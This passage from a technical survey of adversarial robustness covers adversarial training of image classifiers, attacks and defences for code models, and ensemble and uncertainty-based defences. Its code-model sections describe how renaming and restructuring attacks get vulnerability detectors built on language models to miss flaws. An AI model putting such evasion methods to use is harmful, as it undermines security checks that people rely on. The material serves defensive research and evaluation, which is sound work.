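The simplest remedy is to stop training early and keep the version that does best under attack on held-out images. With early stopping alone, Rice and colleagues' network reached 53.42 per cent on RobustBench, slightly above TRADES, although their network was also wider. Some of the apparent gains from better losses may therefore have come from stopping at a better time.

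Adding training images helps far more. Wu and colleagues trained the same vision transformer on different mixtures of real CIFAR-10 images and images from a diffusion model. The model trained only on real images, for the equivalent of 1,000 passes through them, had 77.16 per cent clean accuracy and 56.85 per cent accuracy under PGD. With nine generated images for every real one, these rose to 94.40 and 73.77 per cent. Wu and colleagues didn't need early stopping.

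### From 44 to 74 per cent on CIFAR-10

The standard benchmark is CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The table shows some of the main advances on RobustBench as of April 2026, using its best known robust accuracies, in per cent.

| Year | Method | Images beyond the original 50,000 | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | None | 87.14 | 44.04 |
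| 2019 | TRADES | None | 84.92 | 53.08 |
| 2019 | Training with unlabelled photographs | Real | 89.69 | 59.53 |
| 2020 | A larger network and tuned training | Real | 91.10 | 65.87 |
| 2021 | Training with generated images | 100 million synthetic | 88.74 | 66.10 |
| 2023 | Training with a better diffusion model | 50 million synthetic | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| 2024 | Bartoldson and colleagues | 300 million synthetic | 93.68 | 73.71 |

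The highest entry that used no extra images, real or synthetic, scored 58.09 per cent. So roughly half of the 30-point rise since 2018 depended on extra images and on networks large enough to benefit from them.

The synthetic images come from a generator trained only on the 50,000 training images. It produces new pictures of a requested class, so each picture comes with a label. Bartoldson and colleagues made 100 million images with each of three generators. Their best network was trained on 500 million samples, the equivalent of 10,000 passes through CIFAR-10, but each synthetic image was used at most about twice, so the network had little chance to memorise individual images. Its training data included one real image for every seven synthetic ones. Another of their networks, trained only on synthetic images, still reached 71.7 per cent, above the previous record.

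It is less clear why images from a generator trained on no new photographs help so much. Researchers have mostly credited image quality, and better generators do give better results. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) suggest in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* that quality may not be the main factor. They cite earlier evidence that generated images are easier to classify than real ones, and this ease may steer the network towards simple patterns that generalise well.

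RobustBench still ranked Bartoldson and colleagues' network first in April 2026. (A modified version called MeanSparse scored 75.28 per cent under AutoAttack, but an adapted attack reduced that to 73.10.) In 2025, Wu and colleagues had reported a higher score than the first-ranked network's for a large vision transformer, which the leaderboard didn't list. Their network scored 74.97 per cent under AutoAttack (74.94 in one of their tables), with 95.76 per cent clean accuracy.

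Their result also shows that 300 million different images aren't necessary, since they used 50 million. They trained for the same 10,000 passes, so the network saw each synthetic image about eight times. Training length mattered more than network size. After 2,000 passes, the large transformer was less than a point ahead of one with under a third as many parameters, and the extra 8,000 passes added 2.8 points.

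Robust accuracy is much lower on harder data. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the best known robust accuracy on RobustBench in April 2026 was 42.66 per cent, and Wu and colleagues' transformer reached 44.07 per cent.

### A scaling law with a ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues also asked how far more computing could take this approach. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, and fitted a formula to the loss on attacked test images:

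loss = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E.

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and A, B, a and b are fitted constants. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but no amount of computing reduces E. Both B and E depend on image quality, measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a score that is zero when generated images match real ones statistically. E was 0.56 for one of the better generators, which had an FID of 1.76, and 0.48 for a hypothetical perfect generator. The formula also predicted the losses for two generators left out of the fit.

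According to the formula, with good images, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate. A hundred times more computing should go into about nine times as many parameters and eleven times as many images. By that standard, the 2023 record holder, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the amount of computing used to train it. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computing to train a network with 79 million parameters, and robust accuracy rose from 70.69 to 71.59 per cent.

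The formula, converted from loss to accuracy, levels off near 90 per cent even with perfect synthetic images and unlimited computing. That ceiling is also their estimate of human performance. Getting close to it would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or by their estimate 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors of the time. Their record network took a little over 10²¹ operations, roughly a billionth as many.

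An extrapolation across nine powers of ten can't be precise. The fit also covers only WideResNets and one training recipe, and Wu and colleagues' transformers got more robustness from fewer distinct images. A better architecture or algorithm could shift the curve considerably, and Bartoldson and colleagues think progress has to come from such changes. Their conclusion that scaling up the current recipe won't solve the problem doesn't depend on the exact exponent.

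### Attacked images that no longer fit their labels

The test itself may account for part of the ceiling on accuracy. AutoAttack fooled the record network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of Bartoldson and colleagues' team and GPT-4 tried to classify those attacked images, and the three people later classified the originals too. The people averaged about 64 per cent on the 2,629 attacked images, which would give them 90.46 per cent on the full set if they classified the other 7,371 attacked images correctly.

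The attacked images themselves explain many of the mistakes. In some, the attack blurred the object into the background. In others, it produced a recognisable object of another class. For example, people no longer saw a horse in one image labelled "horse". Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that the original label no longer fits about 10 per cent of attacked images.

That figure is probably a little high. The pictures are only 32 pixels across, and people also mislabelled more than a tenth of the originals in this group, so the attack didn't cause every human error. A stricter count in the same study treats an image as valid if at least two of the four classifiers got it right, or one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images (7.3 per cent of the test set) were invalid. In 39 per cent of those, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. Excluding the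 invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71 to 79.49 per cent.

The 8/255 limit was chosen on the assumption that such a small change wouldn't lead anyone to relabel an image. This is reasonable for an ordinary network, because the attack can exploit patterns that people don't use. Robust networks rely less on those patterns, so an attacker has to alter what the picture shows. As networks become more robust, the standard benchmark will increasingly count answers that a person would also give as errors.

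The human estimate comes from only three team members, and the attacks targeted the network rather than them. The estimate's close match with the scaling law's ceiling could therefore be partly a coincidence.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks rarely report how accurate the same network would have been with ordinary training. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) made this comparison in July 2026 for 186 networks from RobustBench. The table gives mean clean accuracy in per cent and mean gaps in percentage points. An "exact match" compares a robust network with an ordinary one of the same architecture. The "all matches" column also includes 94 networks that Bunzel had to compare with an ordinary network of a related architecture.

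| Images and budget | Networks | Clean accuracy | Gap, all matches | Gap, exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79 | −3.50 | −4.04 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49 | −7.59 | −7.92 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12 | −8.52 | −8.52 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61 | −17.47 | −13.96 |

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the average robust network makes about 12.5 errors per 100 clean images, against about 5 for its ordinary counterpart.

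The CIFAR-100 figure of 17.47 looks too high. Bunzel puts the leading CIFAR-100 network, with 75.13 per cent clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its match. The match would then have 95.34 per cent accuracy, the figure Bunzel gives for the same substitute architecture on CIFAR-10. An ordinary network of this kind would do much worse with 100 classes, so the 95.34 probably comes from CIFAR-10. The exact matches avoid this problem, and their gap of about 14 points is still the largest of the four.

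These averages also include many old networks. On CIFAR-10, the 2024 record holder classifies 93.68 per cent of clean images correctly, only about a point below the 94.78 per cent of the ordinary WideResNet that RobustBench lists for comparison. This comparison somewhat understates the accuracy lost to adversarial training, because the ordinary network had neither the synthetic images nor the larger architecture. The best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5 per cent.

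Some loss of accuracy on unaltered inputs may be unavoidable. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues gave a theoretical argument for this, which a simple example illustrates. Suppose each input has one strong measurement, +1 or −1, that indicates the right class 95 per cent of the time and that the attacker can't reverse. It also has 900 weak measurements, each averaging +0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other, with random noise of standard deviation 1. Averaging the weak measurements cancels most of the noise and gives the right answer 99.9 per cent of the time. But an attacker who can shift every value by 0.2 can turn an average of +0.1 into −0.1, and the averaging classifier is then almost always wrong. A robust classifier has to rely on the strong measurement, so it is right only 95 per cent of the time. Adversarial training produces the same preference for a few strong values in a linear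 classifier.

### Attacks that were not part of training

All these scores come from attacks that use the kind of change the defender trained against. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 networks on nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. Some attacks used the usual pixel budgets. Others shifted colours, moved pixels slightly, warped the image elastically or altered its JPEG compression. Another limited the change by perceptual distance, a neural network's estimate of how different two images look to people.

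Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so Dai and colleagues compared each network with a specialist, a ResNet-18 trained on the attack being tested. The score is the network's accuracy as a percentage of the specialist's, so a network with 30 per cent accuracy scores 50 if the specialist has 60 per cent. The best average over all 180 tests was 67.76, but no network scored above 3.30 on its worst test. Since a specialist's accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent, the network that scored 3.30 was at most 3.3 per cent accurate on that test, where guessing among ten classes would give 10 per cent. The specialist was about 30 times as accurate, so the attack was not impossible to resist.

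Elastic warping and small pixel shifts were the hardest to resist. Training within an ℓ∞ budget gives little protection against them, because moving an edge by one pixel can change the values along it by far more than 8/255. The measures that raised the CIFAR-10 record did little for the worst case in separate tests with networks trained against perceptual attacks. A million synthetic images improved the average score but barely changed the worst one. Larger networks usually scored lower than smaller ones. Longer training raised the average score but lowered the worst one, mainly because of elastic attacks.

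That study included no networks from 2024 or later, but newer results show a milder form of the same problem. Huang and colleagues report that the 2023 record network, trained for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, keeps 69.78 per cent accuracy against ℓ2 attacks with a budget of 0.5. The same architecture trained for that ℓ2 budget keeps about 85 per cent. Later in 2023, a modified architecture beat the record by 0.4 points but was about a point worse on the ℓ2 test, so a small leaderboard gain may not mean a network is more robust in general.

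### Learning from a diffusion model's features

A diffusion model can contribute more than extra images. To remove noise from a picture, it has to compute internal features that describe what the picture shows. Huang and colleagues use these as an additional target in adversarial training:

total loss = adversarial training loss − λ · similarity(P(h), d).

h is the classifier's features for an attacked image, and d is the diffusion model's features for the unattacked image with a little noise added. P is a small network that translates between the two, and λ, set to 1.2, controls the strength of the extra term. The diffusion model stays fixed during training. Afterwards, the defender discards it and P, so the finished classifier is as fast as before.

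The table gives results, in per cent, for training with and without this term. The ℓ2 column shows results against a kind of attack not used in training, with a budget of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 2.0 for ImageNet.

| Network and data | Clean | Robust (ℓ∞) | ℓ2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet, no synthetic images | 84.62 → 89.18 | 55.27 → 57.71 | 62.28 → 66.10 |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer, 50 million synthetic | 94.35 → 95.13 | 71.31 → 72.03 | 72.00 → 73.68 |
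| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B, 4 million synthetic | 74.40 → 76.30 | 54.34 → 56.42 | 43.54 → 47.64 |

The gains in ordinary robust accuracy are modest, particularly on CIFAR-10 with many synthetic images, but clean accuracy also rises. In all three cases, accuracy improves more against the ℓ2 attack than against the ℓ∞ attack.

A control experiment suggests that learning to generate images is important. Huang and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with a similar network that had learned to classify noisy images. With a WideResNet and a million synthetic images, robust accuracy fell from 64.09 to 62.62 per cent, below the 63.35 per cent that the same training gave with no extra term. They also tried turning the diffusion model itself into a robust classifier, but this worked less well than using it as a guide and took longer to train.

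### Robust networks and human categories

Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested whether four robust ImageNet classifiers sort images much as people do. One might expect this because attacks on robust networks often change what people see too. For each pair of classifiers, the researchers chose two classes, such as "lion" and "race car", and searched an image generator for pictures that one classifier confidently put in the first class and the other in the second. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each of the 1,008 images.

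On images designed to make two classifiers disagree, each classifier agreed with individual people 48.6 to 51.3 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing. People agreed with the majority of the other participants 85.0 to 86.8 per cent of the time.

The average over the four classifiers had to be about 50 per cent, because the two classifiers disagree on every such image and each human answer matches exactly one of them. One classifier could still have scored far above the others. In a simulation by Reznik and colleagues, a classifier whose predictions matched human judgement would have scored about 86 per cent on these images, but none of the four came close to that.

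A fairer comparison is with 17 other robust networks that were not used to make the images. On average, they agreed with individual people 67.3 per cent of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3 per cent of the time. Networks that resisted PGD better did not agree measurably more with people, although 17 networks are too few to rule out a modest link.

These results are consistent with the networks' robustness scores, because adversarial training specifies labels only within a small distance of the training images, and most of the generated pictures presumably lie well outside it. People still classify many of these pictures consistently, but the min-max objective doesn't specify where a network's decision boundaries should lie in that region.

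## Adversarial training of code models

Adversarial training for source code uses the same min-max objective, except that the inner step maximises the loss over S(x), the set of permitted versions of the program x, instead of over small changes to the pixels. PGD can't take small steps between variable names, and there are too many combinations of names to try them all, so all the methods below use a program that can be found quickly and has a high loss, though not necessarily the highest.

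### Finding a bad program

Huangzhao Zhang and colleagues used sampling to find adversarial programs in their MHM attack, then added the renamed programs to the training data. Pavol Bielik and Martin Vechev searched greedily through a small number of candidates. In *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019) followed the gradient and then rounded the result to a real name.

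Their attack uses the gradient to choose the variable name that should mislead the model most, renames the variable, and runs the model on the new program to check the result, repeating if necessary. In one case, renaming array to ttypes in a sorting function changed the model's prediction from "sort" to "contains", with 99.97 per cent confidence.

*Semantic Robustness of Models of Source Code* (Ramakrishnan, Henkel and colleagues, 2020) proves that finding the worst sequence of edits is PSPACE-hard, which computer scientists believe is harder than the NP-complete problems that arise for images. The proof uses sequences that can be exponentially long. The theorem doesn't apply to the short sequences the paper uses in practice, because a proposed attack of five edits can be checked quickly.

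### Hiding names or training on attacks

Yefet and colleagues also compared several defences. They used code2vec, which predicts a Java method's name from its body, and a dataset of 16 million methods. They tested two attacks, one that renamed a single variable and one that added an unused variable with a carefully chosen name. They used each attack both to cause any error and to make the model predict the name "run".

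The table gives the F1 score without an attack, then the percentage of predictions that withstood each attack. The test set included only methods that the original model had named correctly, so that model's F1 score is 100.

| Defence | F1 | Renaming, any error | Renaming, "run" | Unused variable, any error | Unused variable, "run" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 6.0 | 51.52 | 22.83 | 77.63 |
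| Hide all variable names, no retraining | 79.98 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Hide all variable names, retrain | 90.40 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Hide the most unusual name | 97.92 | 74.35 | 96.49 | 96.73 | 95.76 |
| Adversarial training | 94.98 | 68.80 | 94.48 | 99.33 | 99.98 |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 85.12 | 13.59 | 68.94 | 31.07 | 56.64 |

The defender hides names by replacing every variable with the same "unknown" symbol. This also hides which occurrences belong to the same variable. Numbered placeholders would preserve that information, so they might reduce accuracy less. The outlier defence hides only the name whose vector lies furthest from the average of the other names and constants, and only if the distance exceeds a threshold.

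Adversarial training adds the loss on an attacked copy of each program to the ordinary loss, and takes about three times as long as normal training. Fine-tuning trains a finished model for one more pass, using only attacked programs. It did much worse on both measures, perhaps because that pass included no ordinary programs. Limiting the vocabulary to common names gave almost no protection against renaming.

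Yefet and colleagues recommend both outlier detection and adversarial training, but their results favour adversarial training. In a test with ten target labels, renaming got past the outlier defence and produced the answer "load" for 39.7 per cent of methods. Each of these successes is also an error, so the defence's robustness to renaming is at most 60.3 per cent. The search for any error gave 74.35 per cent, so it must have missed many names that work. The same check doesn't lower the figure for adversarial training. The attacker also knew nothing about the outlier detector.

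Even the 68.80 per cent for adversarial training comes from a light attack, which tried only about six new names for a variable. The F1 scores, however, probably overstate how much retraining lowers performance, because the test set leaves out methods that the original model named wrongly and a retrained model might name correctly.

### Training on one edit, attacking with five

Ramakrishnan and colleagues studied attackers who apply a sequence of k edits. Their training objective is

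minimise over w: E[ max L(w, q(x), y) ], with the maximum taken over every sequence q of k edits.

There are eight kinds of edit. Three rename a local variable, a parameter or a field. The others add dead code, add a print statement, wrap the function in an error handler, unroll a loop once, or replace "true" or "false" with an equivalent comparison. There are 8⁵ = 32,768 possible sequences of five edits, not counting the choice of names. Training therefore used only one edit at a time (k = 1) and several shortcuts.

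1. Before training, a program applies each edit to each function and leaves a hole where the edit needs a name or a piece of text.
2. The gradient fills the holes, with new choices only once every one or two passes through the data.
3. For each batch, training uses whichever edit gives the highest loss over the whole batch.
4. The total loss gives a weight of 0.4 to the original functions and 0.6 to the attacked ones.

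The task was again to predict a function's name. The seq2seq model takes the function as a sequence of tokens, and code2seq takes paths through the function's syntax tree. The table gives F1 scores before and after adversarial training, under gradient-guided attacks with one and five edits.

| Model and data | No attack | One edit | Five edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, Java (code2seq data) | 37.8 → 40.7 | 23.3 → 32.0 | 11.5 → 26.3 |
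| Tokens, Java (CodeSearchNet) | 32.3 → 37.8 | 17.2 → 32.8 | 9.8 → 29.7 |
| Tokens, Python (CodeSearchNet) | 28.9 → 36.2 | 16.2 → 32.2 | 10.4 → 29.4 |
| Tokens, Python (Py150) | 34.3 → 41.8 | 22.0 → 37.1 | 16.5 → 33.4 |
| Paths, Java (code2seq data) | 41.4 → 43.6 | 24.6 → 31.6 | 15.5 → 27.3 |
| Paths, Java (CodeSearchNet) | 39.2 → 40.6 | 19.6 → 27.5 | 12.1 → 22.0 |
| Paths, Python (CodeSearchNet) | 37.4 → 37.3 | 21.0 → 23.8 | 15.6 → 20.6 |
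| Paths, Python (Py150) | 39.7 → 40.2 | 23.7 → 29.5 | 18.2 → 25.1 |

Training on single edits also helped against sequences of five. On average, the token model kept 36 per cent of its F1 score under the five-edit attack before this training and 76 per cent after it. For the path model, the share rose only from 39 to 59 per cent. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest that one edit can alter many of the paths this model takes as input, which would make it harder to protect.

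The five-edit attack was weaker than its name suggests, because it tried only ten random sequences per function. With 50 sequences, one of the trained models' scores dropped from 29.7 to 27.4. The attacks also used the same eight edits as the training, so the result applies to longer combinations of those edits, not to new edits.

### Why cheap training doesn't collapse here

Training with random names in the holes gave much of the protection of gradient-guided training. On the CodeSearchNet Java functions, it raised the token model's score under the gradient-guided one-edit attack from 17.2 to 30.1, compared with 32.8 for gradient-guided training. For the path model, random names gave roughly half of the improvement on average.

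One-step adversarial training on images can collapse because the network learns to have a low loss at the end of the attack's step while the loss partway along it stays high. Renaming an identifier has no intermediate points. The attack produces a real program, and training lowers the loss on exactly that program.

A code model could still learn misleading gradients that steer the attack towards harmless names. If that had happened here, random names should have done about as much damage as gradient-chosen ones, but the gradient-guided attack was still stronger for both models on all four datasets after gradient-guided training. The gap had narrowed, however, and a thorough search without gradients would be a better test.

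### SPACE: training on names that don't exist

Li, Wu and Zhao (2022), in *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Code Comprehension*, avoid the discrete search by perturbing the token vectors. Their method, SPACE, uses one perturbation δ for each identifier and adds it wherever that identifier occurs. It does not perturb keywords such as "while". SPACE uses PGD to search for a harmful δ of length at most ε. Training averages the weight gradients from all the PGD steps, so the steps that search for δ also help to train the model.

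With GraphCodeBERT as the defect classifier, SPACE reduced MHM's attack success rate from 55.17 to 44.32 per cent and ALERT's from 76.95 to 65.89 per cent. Even with SPACE, ALERT fooled the model on two thirds of the programs it had classified correctly. Random perturbations, applied consistently to each identifier, accounted for about two thirds of the gain against ALERT.

Most of the vectors that SPACE trains on belong to no name at all. This wastes some effort on inputs that no attacker can produce, but the more serious problem is the names that it leaves out. If e_a is the vector of the current name and e_b that of the new one, training covers the renaming only when

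‖e_b − e_a‖ ≤ ε.

An attacker can choose a new variable name whose embedding is far from the original's. He can also replace a one-token name with one that splits into several tokens, such as CPUArchState, and perturbing the existing vectors can't add tokens. So a model could withstand every perturbation within the ε limit and still fail when someone renames a variable. The MHM and ALERT results matter more here than any test within that limit, because only attacks that use real names can measure robustness to renaming.

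In Han and colleagues' later tests with CodeBERT, SPACE also gave some protection against CODA, an attack that restructures code as well as renaming variables. SPACE reduced CODA's success rate in clone detection from 38.10 to 21.03 per cent, while RoPGen, which trains on real edited programs, reduced it to 10.51 per cent.

### RoPGen: training on borrowed styles

Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) designed *RoPGen* for authorship attribution. They list 23 features of coding style that a tool can change automatically, such as how a programmer names variables, increments a counter, allocates memory or splits a program into functions. Training has three parts.

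1. The tool rewrites each training program in the style of every other author, but keeps the real author's label. If Alice wrote a program, the model must still answer "Alice" when it looks like Bob's work.
2. It makes a second set of programs with smaller changes, such as altering one feature at a time.
3. The full network trains on the originals and the first set. Several narrower versions of it, which use only the first 80 per cent or more of the nodes in each layer, train on the second set. They share weights with the full network, and training minimises the sum of all the losses.

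In one test with 204 programmers, an attack that hid the author's style succeeded against 94.8 per cent of programs before adversarial training and 15.0 per cent after it. But that attack uses the same tool and the same 23 features as the training, and it never queries the model, so it can't adapt to the defence. Against Quiring and colleagues' tree search, which does query the model, the success rate fell only from 87.7 to 58.3 per cent when the attacker could make three edits. With five edits, it was 66.6 per cent.

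With simpler forms of training on the same data, protection against one attack transfers poorly to another. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Training | Tree search | Style hiding |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.7 | 94.8 |
| With tree-search examples added | 61.4 | 100.0 |
| With imitated styles added | 80.6 | 15.8 |
| RoPGen | 58.3 | 15.0 |

Either of the simpler methods would have seemed successful to a defender who tested only the attack used in training. The combination works better, but it covers only the two attacks its designers anticipated.

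### Does training on edits improve clean accuracy?

Adversarial training usually lowers the clean accuracy of image models, but it raised the token model's F1 score on all four of Ramakrishnan and colleagues' datasets. This is probably because the edited programs are correct, labelled examples, which give the model more data to learn from.

The results only partly support this. Adding one randomly edited copy of every function, which doubles the data, raised the token model's clean F1 score by an average of 0.4 points. Training on the hardest of the eight edits for each batch raised it by 5.8 points. That gain was the same with random names as with the worst names found using the gradient, so it seems to come from training on many difficult versions of each function, rather than from the amount of data or from resistance to the names an attacker would choose.

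The SPACE experiments fit the extra-data explanation less well. Training on real edited programs changed CodeBERT's accuracy in defect detection from 62.08 to 63.25 per cent and GraphCodeBERT's from 64.06 to 63.47. SPACE, which adds no valid programs, raised them to 66.01 and 66.12. With about 2,700 test functions, each accuracy could be off by nearly two points, so the small changes could be due to chance. But if valid extra data were the whole explanation, the real programs should have helped at least as much as the imaginary vectors. SPACE probably works more like other forms of training noise, which stop a model from memorising details of a small dataset.

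RoPGen raised one attribution model's accuracy on the 204 programmers from 88.2 to 92.1 per cent, but lowered another's from 84.8 to 67.6. Each programmer had only eight files, so extra data should have been especially useful. The second model reads paths through the syntax tree, like code2seq, which gained little clean accuracy.

How much an attacker can change at once probably matters too. An image attacker can reverse thousands of weak patterns together, so a robust network can't rely on any of them. An attacker who renames one variable leaves every other name in place, so a robust code model can still use names as long as it doesn't rely on any single one.

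### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Most of these experiments used models that are tiny by current standards, but larger models are not reliably more robust. *SoK* (2025) compared six large language models with a smaller fine-tuned one and found that accuracy on ordinary code did not predict robustness. *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* (2025) used GPT-4 to rewrite programs and found that attacks succeeded less often against models with 125 million parameters than against two larger ones, including one with 1.3 billion. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025) found that most of the detectors it tested performed worse after simple structural rewrites, such as converting loops or reversing comparisons.

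*Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* measured the share of detected vulnerabilities that a model still flags under all five of the paper's attacks. CodeAstra, a specialised detector, flagged 69 per cent of the vulnerable functions in their original form. Only 5 per cent of those detections survived attacks developed on another model, and 0.12 per cent survived attacks developed on CodeAstra itself. GPT-5-mini kept the most detections, 56 per cent, but was tested only against attacks developed on another model.

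The same study is the clearest recent test of adversarial fine-tuning. The researchers retrained Llama 3.1 8B using LoRA, which saves computing resources by training only a small set of added weights. Identifier attacks then succeeded twice as often as before. The attack's success rate on the original model had a standard deviation of 11 percentage points across different sets of sample functions, so chance is unlikely to explain the doubling. The training may have taught the model to ignore the particular strings it had seen without making it less sensitive to names in general. Retraining also lowered the model's detection rate for vulnerabilities in unaltered code by 6.3 percentage points.

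The natural remedy would be to train against fresh attacks, as image networks do in every batch, but this takes a lot of compute for large language models. On a model with 32 billion parameters, optimising one attack string for one kind of edit takes about 20 hours on a single H100 processor. Refreshing the strings for all five kinds ten times during training would take about 1,000 hours. Even for the much smaller CodeBERT, Han and colleagues needed 39 hours to apply RoPGen to defect detection and 95 hours for clone detection, whereas SPACE took 37 minutes and just under three hours respectively.

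Random edits might give large models most of the benefit of adversarial training with a fraction of the computation, as they did for Ramakrishnan and colleagues' token model. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes training on transformed code as the main defence, but warns that it can harm performance on ordinary code and fail against new kinds of attack.

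Other recent tests do less to rule out such failures. *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (2026) fine-tuned models on examples from one attack and tested them on examples from others, using separate programs for training and testing. Fine-tuning on the paper's own attack, Strike, improved robustness across attacks without lowering clean performance, though the gains were smaller for code summarisation. Testing on other attacks is better than testing on the training attack alone, but the test examples were fixed in advance. Wang and colleagues also tested their fine-tuned code-search model on two fixed sets of adversarial examples, one generated against the model before fine-tuning and the other against a different model.

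## Changing the classifier's design

Classifier robustifying, the last of the six families, changes a network's structure or combines several networks, whereas adversarial training changes only what a network learns. Yuan and colleagues illustrated it with two designs from 2017, one that outputs an estimate of its uncertainty and one that combines the votes of specialist classifiers. Neither used adversarial training, but most strong designs since then have, which makes it hard to tell how much the structure contributes.

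### Uncertainty from a Gaussian process

Bradshaw, Matthews and Ghahramani (2017), in *Adversarial Examples, Uncertainty, and Transfer Testing Robustness*, replaced the last layer of an image network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that makes predictions from an input's similarity to known examples. If the layers below turn two images into features h and h′, their similarity is

k(h, h′) = exp(−‖h − h′‖² / 2ℓ²),

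where ℓ sets the scale. Identical features have a similarity of 1, and features 3ℓ apart have a similarity of about 0.01. Far from all the training data, the similarities vanish and the class probabilities become nearly equal, which amounts to "don't know". An ordinary last layer usually becomes more confident the further an input lies from its decision boundary.

On handwritten digits, the hybrid's error rate rose much more slowly under the fast gradient sign method than an ordinary network's. Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack failed on 381 of 1,000 digits.

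That failure rate is suspicious because the attack has no fixed budget. It could change an image of a seven into an image of a one, so a working attack should succeed every time. The hybrid also made more errors on adversarial digits transferred from an ordinary network than on those made with its own gradients. Athalye and colleagues list both results as signs of gradient masking.

An attacker can also target the uncertainty estimate. Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, searched for the smallest change that made a Gaussian process confident of the wrong class without raising its uncertainty. The attack always succeeded, although the confidence often fell just short of the 95 per cent target. On one pair of digits, the average change was no larger than without the uncertainty constraint. They used small two-class problems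 and a plain Gaussian process, so this doesn't directly test the hybrid. But many of their examples also fooled Bayesian neural networks, which also estimate uncertainty, and the estimates were often low.

### Specialists and other ensembles

Abbasi and Gagné (2017), in *Robustness to Adversarial Examples through an Ensemble of Specialists*, noticed that adversarial images of one class are usually misclassified into a few other classes. For each of ten classes, they trained one specialist network on those few classes and another on the rest. With one generalist, this makes 21 networks, 11 of which cover any given class.

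If all 11 networks predict that class, the system averages their outputs. Otherwise, it averages all 21. Even if only one of the 11 predicts another class, the average confidence in the original class is then at most about 10.5/21, or one half, because that network gives it at most 0.5 and the ten networks that don't cover it give it almost nothing. The system can therefore reject inputs whose confidence is below about 0.5.

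Abbasi and Gagné tested this with adversarial images made on a separate network. He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, instead minimised the summed losses of the generalist and every specialist that covered their target class. The attack produced a unanimous wrong vote on every digit they tried. The average ℓ2 change was 2.50, 81 per cent more than was needed to fool a single network. A follow-up, *Toward Adversarial Robustness by Diversity in an Ensemble* (2020), reports a considerably lower white-box attack success rate against specialists than against an ordinary ensemble, but that may only mean the attack was weak.

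He and colleagues also combined three separately designed detectors: Gong's detector, Metzen's detector and Feinman's density score. On CIFAR-10, the ℓ2 change needed for a successful attack rose only from 0.11 with no detector to 0.18 with all three. Transfer between detectors helps explain this small increase, since 92 per cent of the images made to evade Metzen's detector also evaded Feinman's, and 51 per cent evaded Gong's.

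Feature squeezing worked little better. On digits, evading a combination of colour reduction and smoothing required an average change of 4.76, against 3.86 for colour reduction alone. On CIFAR-10, the combination seemed easier to evade than colour reduction alone, at 0.60 against 0.95. But an image that evades the combination will almost always evade colour reduction alone too, so the attack on colour reduction alone had probably missed smaller changes that would have worked.

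Later ensembles had similar problems. The diverse ensemble re-evaluated in 2020 had no robust accuracy. *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* (2020) found that ensembles based on transformed inputs also fell short under adaptive attack.

### An ensemble inside one network

"Ensemble everything everywhere" (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) builds an ensemble within a single network. It gives the network noisy copies of the image at several resolutions and attaches a small classifier to each of several layers. A rule called CrossMax combines the classifiers' logits. It subtracts each layer's highest logit from all of that layer's logits, then subtracts each class's highest remaining value across the layers from all of that class's values. Each class's final score is its third-highest value across the layers, so that no single layer can determine the answer.

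The inventors claimed robust accuracies of 72 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 48 per cent on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. They also argued that gradient masking did not explain these results, because an attack that started from a blank image and aimed at "cat" drew cat-like features, as attacks on robust networks often do.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) retrained the network with the released code and attacked 100 test images at 8/255. The table gives the accuracy under attack, in per cent.

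| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| PGD on a copy that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| The same, averaged over random draws | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| The same, with more steps and draws and a different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |

Removing CrossMax while making the adversarial images lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 more than any other step after AutoAttack. The images still fooled the complete defence, including CrossMax, so CrossMax had mainly been hiding the gradients. The cat-like pictures were genuine but weak evidence of robustness, because a network can have interpretable gradients without being robust.

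The first version of the re-evaluation also had a serious error, a bug that allowed changes ten times larger than the budget. Fort discovered the bug. Zhang and colleagues corrected it and now recommend saving the attacked images and checking them with a separate program.

### Limiting how fast the output can change

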